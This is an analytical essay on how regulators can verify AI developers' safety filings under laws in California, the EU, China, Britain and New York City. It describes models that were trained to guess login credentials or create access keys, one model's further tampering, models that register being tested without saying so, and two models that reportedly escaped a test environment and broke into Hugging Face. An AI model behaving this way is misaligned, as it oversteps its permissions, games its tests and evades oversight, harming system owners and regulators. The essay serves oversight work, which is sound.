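# Checking AI developers' safety self-assessments without independent access to the model

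## What developers file and what a regulator can see

A self-assessment is an AI developer's own account of what a model is for, what data went into it, how it did on the developer's tests and what risks remain. The account becomes a filing when the developer submits it to a public authority, or publishes it because a law requires publication. An official then has to decide whether to believe it, often without being able to examine the model freely. The developer may be dishonest, or may describe in good faith what it set out to build when the model has learned something else.

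### What a filing contains

In most filings, the developer states what the model is for and how it should behave, describes the training data, reports the results of its own safety tests, and lists the safeguards around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

Developers' filings vary greatly in detail. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer releasing a new "frontier" model (one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power) must publish a transparency report. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, all of which would fit on one page. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks they test for and what safeguards each result triggers. They may redact it to protect trade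 secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law does not set a standard for the quality of either document. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is one of the longer reports, at more than 200 pages. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. This one describes the training data in a single paragraph, which mentions public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but doesn't give their proportions. Nearly everything else is about tests, most of which Anthropic ran in-house.

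Even a document of that length omits a good deal. Anthropic bases its conclusion that AI is not yet dramatically speeding up its own research partly on internal measurements that it redacted from the public version of its risk report. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the previous card. Before publishing the newer card, Anthropic had an earlier Claude model compare a draft of one chapter with the company's internal discussions. The review described the draft as accurate but objected to its omissions, including two observations by outside testers that appeared only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third-party approval to say more.

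### Why a developer knows its model mainly by testing

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which together turn an input into an output. An automatic procedure sets the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, it repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In the second, post-training, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, people or other programs score the results, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

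The developer may well have a long written statement of how the model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution. But the statement affects the model's weights only through examples and scores, and the finished weights contain no readable list of rules that an engineer could compare with it. The developer mostly has to find out how the model handles a kind of request by trying it. Tools for inspecting the model's internals supplement this testing but don't replace it.

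### Intention, reward, learned behaviour and product

A sentence such as "the model is designed to act within the user's permissions" can refer to four things, and filings tend not to distinguish them. The first is what the developer intends. The second is the behaviour that training rewards, which may not match that intention. The third is the model's learned objective, meaning whatever its behaviour in fact tends to bring about. The fourth is the product customers use, which is the model plus filters, instructions and sometimes other models.

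An episode in Anthropic's card shows how the first three can differ. In part of its training, the model operated a computer through the screen. A small fraction of the tasks opened on a login page but supplied no password. Runs scored better if the model got past the login anyway, so the training unintentionally favoured guessing common credentials such as "admin / admin123" or, in more extreme cases, creating new access keys. Anthropic's staff then built a separate test using computer environments that had not shown the flaw in training. Every production Claude model they tested still tried to guess credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious tampering in around 20% of its runs.

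Suppose Anthropic had filed a declared purpose before anyone noticed the login tasks, stating that the model completes computer tasks within the permissions it receives. Its staff could have signed this sincerely because it described what they intended, but it would have been false as a description of the model. A routine internal check might have missed the error, because Anthropic had checked these training tasks using older models that were too weak to find some of the shortcuts. When it audited the whole set, it found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded such shortcuts or made one available. This mismatch between intention and behavior was accidental, unlike in studies where researchers deliberately plant hidden objectives in models to see whether auditors can find them.

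The product can differ from the model in ways that are just as easy to miss. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, has stricter filters that can pass risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one test of coding tasks containing hidden malicious instructions, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. The attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases that Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall success rate of 9.26% is a fair measure of the product but would be a poor guide to the Fable 5.1 model.

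### Levels of access

What a regulator can find out about this depends on what it can access. The usual terms for types of access come from software security, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. The table applies them to the login case.

| Access | What the checker gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Records about the model, such as training logs and test reports | Did any training task give credit for getting past a login page without a password? |
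| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Given a login page and no password, does the model guess? |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal values, such as the probability of each word | In runs where the model asked the user for help, how close was it to guessing? |
| White-box | The weights, and the activations (the values the model computes as it works) | Is there an internal sign that the model treats the page as a test, when its written reasoning never mentions one? |

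Documentation access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, is separate from access to the model itself. An evaluator can have the complete weights without being able to inspect the training data, or have every record without being able to query the model. The boundaries between the other types of access are less settled. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains the model further on data of its own choosing to bring out hidden abilities, as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. So when a developer reports that it gave an evaluator "grey-box access", the regulator should ask for a list of what that included and how long the evaluator had, since an evaluator with a week can do little beyond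 running existing tests.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. That seems right, since a test report can describe a different version of the model, whereas answers to a tester's queries come from whatever system is responding. But the paper also treats black-box results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong. Anthropic's own white-box analyses found signs that Mythos 5.1 sometimes registers that it is being tested without saying so in its output, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. A tester who queries Fable 5.1 may also be mostly questioning Opus 4.8, as in the coding test.

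Casper and colleagues raise the more basic objection that there are too many possible inputs to test, so testers can only sample them by guessing where problems might lie. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are behaviours triggered only by particular inputs. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box access can still be a minimum requirement, but a test that finds no problems supports a much weaker conclusion than one that does.

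Developers can give outsiders deeper access without handing over the model's weights. Under structured access, an outsider runs agreed tests through a controlled interface. These tests could in principle include white-box methods, but as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed commercial model.

### Four ways to lack independent access

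"The regulator has no access" can describe quite different situations, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest reason a regulator may be unable to examine a model is that it has no legal power to do so. California's law requires developers to explain themselves, but that duty does not by itself give a state official who doubts the explanation access to the model. The European Union was in a similar position for a year. Its AI Act bound providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

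Since then the Commission has had the legal power to demand documents, evaluate models, obtain access for that purpose and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But it may lack the people and computers to use these powers fully. The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Anthropic's assessment of just one model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) involved tens of thousands of purpose-made test transcripts, hundreds of which experts read. The Commission's first formal step, on 24 August, was to send providers requests for information, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers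 from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A small unit might be expected to start this way, because asking for documents takes far fewer people than testing a model. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, which Uuk (2026) summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

Outside evaluators sometimes get access to a model, but on the developer's terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a small number of its own tests, for which it had 10 business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate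 for most evaluations. METR wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, so a regulator that cited the assessment as outside confirmation of the filing would be claiming more than METR did.

Such terms are common, and some are worse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of early audits to describe "external" assessments in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Even embedded assessment, where an outside evaluator works inside the company with employee-like access, depends on the developer's consent unless a law requires the developer to allow it.

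Finally, the regulator may get access only after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, on their own, left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The Commission's enforcement powers were still some days away, so it had no right to inspect, and it had received no early warning. An investigation after the event can be very informative, since there are logs of what the model did outside a test, but it comes too late for people who have already relied on the filing. Sometimes it leads to a change in the filing. Anthropic raised its published estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after outside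 evaluators caught incidents that its internal tests had missed.

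## How existing filing systems check what they receive

Several governments already collect filings about algorithms and AI models, and they differ most in what officials do with them. Chinese officials try out public chatbots before launch. California relies on publication and fines. The European Commission can test models itself but has started by requesting documents. Britain has expert testers, but developers can refuse to let them in. New York City's law on hiring software is much narrower, but two outside teams have looked closely at how it worked in practice.

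### China's two filings

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has run an algorithm registry since 2022. The registry first covered recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products a user sees. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of launching the service. The filing includes the company's name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the text the company proposes to make public.

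A reader learns almost nothing from that public text. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) looked at the first thirty entries, which were usually a single page with six short answers. Weibo, a social media platform, described its "hot search" list as the sum of search, discussion and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed this.

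The private part of the filing is more detailed. Sheehan and Du worked out some of its contents from screenshots in the registry's user manual. Companies have to name each dataset they used for training and its source, state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload a "security self-assessment" as a PDF. The manual doesn't show what the self-assessment must cover. Sheehan and Du concluded that registration did not give the government access to the algorithms or their code, contrary to what some observers had assumed.

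Under the 2022 registry, the CAC has only documentation access. An official could notice that two filings contradict each other, but not that an algorithm behaves differently from its description. Officials may also struggle to understand the documents. In one reported meeting, staff of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to explain their algorithms to the CAC with metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan and Du still saw some use in the registry, because even a skeletal filing can alert a regulator to what it doesn't know and should ask for next. Article 33 of the 2022 regulation also lets the CAC cancel a filing obtained by hiding facts or submitting false material and, in serious cases, fine the company between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (around $14,000 at most).

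For chatbots and other generative AI open to the public, the CAC added a second and much harder procedure. Its legal basis is the Interim Measures of 2023, whose text only repeats the older duties to file and to carry out a security assessment. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by a contributor using the pseudonym Bit Wise, describes how the procedure works in practice. It draws on Chinese legal commentary and on interviews, conducted between April and June 2024, with several lawyers who had guided companies through the procedure.

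According to these lawyers, the company submits a security self-assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used for testing. (A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, now sets pass marks for some of the company's own tests.) The company also gives officials test accounts so they can question the model before launch. If the officials don't like the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and the officials test it again, sometimes for several rounds.

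Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many firms merely register their assessments, whereas Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's reading, at least for public chatbots. One of the lawyers said that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many models were held up or what was wrong with them.

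Test accounts let officials see answers from a working system, which no document can provide. But the results support a narrower conclusion than "the government tested it" suggests. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the tests to concentrate on content security, and the 2023 rules require chatbot output to reflect "core socialist values". A model could pass such a test and still guess passwords whenever a computer task became difficult. A test account also probably connects to the finished service, including its keyword filter, so a good answer may come from the filter rather than the model.

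Repeated retuning also makes the final test weaker evidence. If officials reuse their questions, the company can train the model on those questions alone, which is the problem Casper and colleagues raised about tests that a developer knows in advance. A regulator could avoid this by keeping new questions for the last round. Bit Wise found no official information on what the tests contain, and sources disagreed about who runs them. Some said provincial offices did the testing, others said these offices only forwarded papers to the central CAC, and some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies.

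The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counted 190 accepted models in August 2024, and one lawyer said that year that the agency was struggling to keep up. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245 services, 133 of them added in the previous two months, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on a model someone has already filed. Handling these separately presumably saves work, but an application can add its own instructions and tools to the filed model, and may then behave in ways that nobody tested during the original filing. A live application must display the name and number of the filed model it uses, so a user or an official can at least trace the model.

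The notice still cites the 2023 Interim Measures as the legal basis for filing, but it doesn't describe the tests. The best available description of the test accounts and retuning comes from the lawyers, who said in 2024 that what happened to one company might not happen to another three months later. The details may well have changed since then.

### Publication and fines in California

California has no equivalent of the test account. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and must regularly report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on catastrophic risk from models they use internally (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind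 AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The reports on internal use could be valuable because a company may run a model in-house for some time before the public hears of it.

SB 53 is based on the approach of "trust but verify", a phrase from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They advised the state to draw on companies' expertise by having them publish information about their own systems, and to create robust ways of verifying it independently. The legislature enacted much more of the first recommendation than of the second. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement to address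 opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly.

The attorney general enforces the act but, with no right to test a model, must mostly wait for a visible contradiction, such as one between a company's framework and its system card, or for an employee to come forward. The act protects employees who disclose serious dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. This may be the law's most useful provision against deliberately false filings, but it helps less with honest mistakes, which employees may share.

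A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. A developer can incur the penalty by breaking its own framework, as a watchdog group accused OpenAI of doing with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, or by making a false statement. Section 22757.12 of the code, which sets out the filing duties, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

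The exemption makes sense because few companies would volunteer information if every honest error were an offence. But it also means the law doesn't penalise sincere mistakes like one Anthropic could have made before it noticed the faulty login tasks. A developer that was similarly wrong about a catastrophic risk could make a false statement about it without breaking the law.

The law's incident reports haven't yet filled the gap. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. That is probably why the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face did not have to be reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI also asked it to require developers to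 monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed California's first attempt at such a law, and had supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

OpenAI made this request in the last days of the legislative session. The two AI bills that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September dealt with auditors instead. Under SB 813, the state sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI. Under AB 1405, it must open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out the audits the law covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) defines such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

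That definition is more about the company than the model. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test its framework promised and still learn little about what the model does outside those tests. As Xinhua describes them, neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would be setting up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still being developed.

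California may regulate AI further. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed SB 53 a year after it passed and treated it as a first step that would generate evidence for later policy. They, too, concluded that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

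New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and The Next Web describes both as stronger than California's. New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California's gave them 15 days, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In September 2025, San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reported that New York's legislators had also largely kept their stiff fines and covered models derived from the most advanced ones, although the governor had not yet signed the bill and could still negotiate changes. A shorter deadline means that officials learn sooner that a filing was wrong, but it doesn't help them check the filing beforehand.

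### The European Union's power to test

The European Commission can check beforehand. The AI Act gives it new powers to request documents (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92) and request corrections, up to recalling a model (Article 93). For an evaluation, the Commission can use its own staff or independent experts, and can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

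Under the act, the Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance only when the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the independent scientific panel that advises it. So officials usually have to read the filing closely enough to explain what they can't find out from it. This seems sensible for a small office, but it also gives a provider some room to delay an evaluation by sending more documents.

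The Commission's August requests for information are the kind that Article 91 provides for. Martino Lena's early November article, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), describes the powers but mentions no evaluation or order to correct anything. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the frontier labs, which would be a form of embedded assessment.

Martino Lena thinks that officials need access to the model, but that even with access they would depend on decisions that the developer has made and presented as technical. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model sometimes refused dangerous requests during capability tests. A refusal might mean that the model couldn't do the task or that it wouldn't. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which assumes that the model was capable. This is the cautious choice, but a developer who counted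 them as failures would report less danger from identical behaviour, and an official comparing the two filings could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The EU's Code of Practice gives providers the most direct guidance on what to disclose, but it leaves them considerable discretion over which of these choices to report and how fully to justify them. Martino Lena proposes that the Commission's AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where providers can't avoid such judgements, and have every provider state what it decided at each. This would take few resources and suit an office that works mainly from documents, but it wouldn't show whether a provider had carried out its tests well.

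The Commission can fine a provider who supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, but only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. As in California, a developer who took reasonable care but was wrong about its model would not be fined. The Commission could still test the model and require a correction to the filing.

### Britain's testers have no right of access

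Britain has no legislation on frontier AI safety that would oblige a developer to file a self-assessment. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, is among the best-known public bodies that test frontier models, but it isn't a regulator and tests only what developers agree to show it. For instance, according to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

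Members of Parliament began pressing the government on this after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, members of the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. Before creating a duty to file, Parliament would have to decide who should receive the filings.

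The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the question of access in October. At its first hearing, it put evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees to current representatives of four large developers, then heard from AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to models, of independent verification of safety claims, and of powers to restrict or halt a deployment.

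The committee argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI's assessment differs from the company's. A right of access would solve only the first problem. If AISI tested a model and found it more dangerous than the developer had reported, it could publish its view, but someone else would need the power to act on it. The committee therefore recommends several kinds of legislation together, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

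To require access by law, Parliament would probably have to make it a condition of offering the model in Britain, because most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Some developers might then leave the British market or show AISI only what the law required, which would sometimes be less than they show it now. The committee credits voluntary cooperation with making AISI's work possible and wants to protect that cooperation. But voluntary cooperation is least dependable when a developer expects a bad result, which is when a regulator most needs it.

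The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee. *Guardrails for growth* came out on 18 November, so the government's reply was not yet due in early December.

### How New York City's hiring law fared

There is little evidence on how often any of these checks would catch a bad filing, but some exists for a simpler kind of document in New York City. Since July 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced Local Law 144, which applies to employers who use automated tools to screen job candidates or decide on promotions. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

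Reports under Local Law 144 should be easier to check than a frontier developer's self-assessment, because an outsider does the testing and the law specifies what to measure. The main figure is the impact ratio. For selection decisions, this is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool picks 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers commonly treat anything under 0.8 as a warning sign, though the law requires only that employers report the ratio.

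For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers recruited 155 students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, and the employers' pages on two job sites, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked everything the students found and wrote to the employers about anything missing. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City.

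The roughly 95% of these employers without a published report were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies can use identical software and differ in whether the law applies to them, because one gives the software's score more weight. An employer without a published report may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have an audit that it prefers not to publish. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers who comply but can't tell whether any of the others is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers who answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

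The reports that did appear were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. People in the auditing business told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall short of 0.8, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers said their own data could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but one would expect employers to do so when publishing a bad ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit and publishing nothing carries little risk.

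Frontier AI laws should suffer less from this problem. The few large developers are well known, and SB 53 applies based on computing power and revenue, which leave less room for interpretation than "substantially assists". But only the developer knows exactly how much computing power it used. Developers also have considerable choice over which tests to run and report, so a regulator could see the same favourable numbers.

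The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, then examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results.

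No court or agency has confirmed the 17 potential violations. Both teams reviewed the same published audits, so better access to the hiring tools doesn't seem to explain the difference in their findings. The city had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and a technology office that could have advised on them, but it had used neither. A regulator who can't examine a model may therefore still gain a lot from reading the filing properly.

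The city had also relied on complaints to decide where to investigate. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, so the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. The department told the auditors that it saw no sign of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. The comptroller found that the department could enforce the law proactively but rarely tried to, whereas *Null Compliance* had said the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative.

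The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to investigate all 17 potential violations, to study why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints.

By November 2026 the agency had a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The commissioner can issue subpoenas. Algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities, although it competes with pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights.

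The table compares the systems as they stood in early December 2026.

| System | What the company files | What the public sees | Who checks, and with what access | What can follow a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: algorithm registry | Description, list of datasets, self-assessment | About a page of general description | CAC, from documents | Loss of the filing; fine of up to 100,000 yuan in serious cases |
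| China: public generative AI | Self-assessment, labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions | Successful filings only | CAC or agencies working for it, from documents and test accounts (as of 2024) | CAC can withhold acceptance until the company changes the model |
| California: SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency report, reports to the state on internal risk and incidents | Framework, with redactions, and transparency report | Attorney general enforces; no right under the act to test the model | Up to $1 million per violation, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
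| European Union: AI Act | Technical documentation and answers to the Commission's requests | Summary of training data | Commission, from documents first and then by testing the model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million if intentional or negligent; order to correct |
| United Kingdom | Nothing compulsory for frontier models | Whatever the developer or AISI publishes | AISI, with whatever access the developer grants | No penalty specific to frontier AI |
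| New York City: Local Law 144 | Nothing sent to the city; the employer posts a yearly bias audit | Summary of the audit | City department, so far mostly from posted audits | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for breaches of the law |

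## Turning a filing into claims that can be checked

An official can begin by rewriting the filing as a list of separate claims. For each one, the official notes which version of the model it covers, what evidence the developer offers, and what observation would show the claim to be false. If nobody can name such an observation, the developer has to make the claim more specific.

A claim about test results needs to specify which version of the model was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released that February, reports that expert testers spent 3,526 hours attacking a monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers. But they tested the monitor on earlier models, the last of which was GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI disclosed this and thought a newer model was unlikely to change the results significantly. That may well be true, but it is a separate claim,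 and the 3,526 hours of testing are not evidence for it.

### Six types of claim

Most factual claims in a filing belong to one of six types, and each type needs different evidence. The examples in the table come from the same system card.

| Type | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Expert testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor | Work records that add up to fewer hours |
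| Rate | The model succeeds in about 90% of attempts on a test of breaking into web applications | A much lower score when someone else runs the same test |
| Presence of a capability | The model can work out how an unfamiliar program functions and use a flaw in it to take over a server | Repeated failure under the conditions OpenAI described |
| Absence | The model cannot carry out long operations without human direction | One run in which it does |
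| Origin of data | OpenAI and a partner wrote one set of biology test questions themselves and never published it | An earlier public copy of the questions |
| Identity | The "near-final" version that outside testers received behaves like the released model | A clear difference between the two versions on the same test |

One type of claim is easy to mistake for another. OpenAI gives GPT-5.3-Codex a "combined pass rate" of 80% on 15 simulated computer networks that it had to attack. The model had 16 tries at each network and passed if any of them succeeded, so the figure means that it can successfully attack 12 of the 15 networks at least some of the time. It isn't the share of tries that succeeded, since a model that succeeded once in 16 tries at each of those 12 networks would get the same score as one that succeeded every time.

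Claims that a model lacks an ability need particularly careful rewriting. OpenAI wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex can work alone for long periods. The claim in the table, that the model lacks this ability, is stronger. An internal report containing such evidence would refute OpenAI's sentence, but refuting the claim in the table would take a demonstration by the model. A developer can make the weaker claim true by not looking very hard, so the official should ask which claim the developer means and how it looked for evidence.

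Some sentences in a filing express decisions. Martino Lena gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released it anyway and treated its alignment as the main safeguard. An official could check how often the monitoring fails and at least look for evidence about the model's alignment. But better science won't settle whether the remaining risk was acceptable. For that entry on the list, the official needs to know who made the decision and why.

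### The audit gap

Sorting the claims also shows which ones a regulator can't check with the access it has. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, describe this mismatch as an "audit gap" and try to measure it for whole laws. For each law, they estimate two levels of access:

- A is the level that the evidence accepted under the law presumes.
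- V is the level that independent verifiers can currently get.

V and A use the same five-step scale, which runs from black-box access through documentation, grey-box access and white-box access to checks by a state with legal authority. The audit gap is the distance from V up to A. Seth and Sankarapu code a law green if V is at least as high as A, amber if V is lower but structured access could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that verifiers don't yet have at scale.

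They applied this to 21 laws, standards and voluntary codes. They estimated V from the access that four evaluators, including AISI and METR, routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. Sixteen of the 21 were rated amber. Three were red: California's SB 53, the vetoed bill that preceded it, and the EU AI Act's provisions on human oversight and conformity assessment. A United Nations resolution received no colour. Only Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, was partly green, because it mostly concerns things that black-box tests can measure, such as bias.

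They base their reasoning on a short table of claim types. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims about limits on bias or robustness, and for claims that a capability is present. For claims that a model has no hidden objective or isn't deceptive, they also want evidence from inside the model, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it. They call a claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

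The table has no row for the absence of a capability, but developers regularly argue that a model is safe because it can't do something. OpenAI did so for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The colours depend heavily on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that V partly reflects their view of what a verifier ought to be able to get, and they checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts. Their coding of SB 53 is especially doubtful. They presume the same access under SB 53 as under the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models (black-box tests plus documentation), but they code SB 53 red and the EU rules amber. They justify the red by arguing that SB 53 requires claims such as the absence of hidden objectives, but the law only requires developers to explain how they deal with catastrophic risk. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, whereas The Next Web reports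 that the attorney general can impose them.

The single scale is also a problem because it ranks documentation above black-box access, although the two are separate. V has probably risen since the paper came out in May 2026, because the European Commission has gained its power to test models and Anthropic has committed to embedded outside evaluators. The audit gap is probably more useful for a single claim than for a whole law. For each entry on the list, an official can ask what access a proper check would need and whether the regulator has it.

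Even full access to a model's internals wouldn't close every gap. Seth and Sankarapu grant that methods for reading those internals aren't yet mature enough to close them alone. They think the strongest objection to their proposal is that regulators might replace one kind of fragile evidence with another. Their proposed pilot accepts only claims of the form "the model reliably does X in context C", where the verifier can score X on cases it controls. Their example is a model that refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. This is a good template for rewriting a filing, but it seems to exclude the bare claim that a model has no hidden objective, even though such claims were one of the main reasons for writing the paper.

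### Four kinds of assessment

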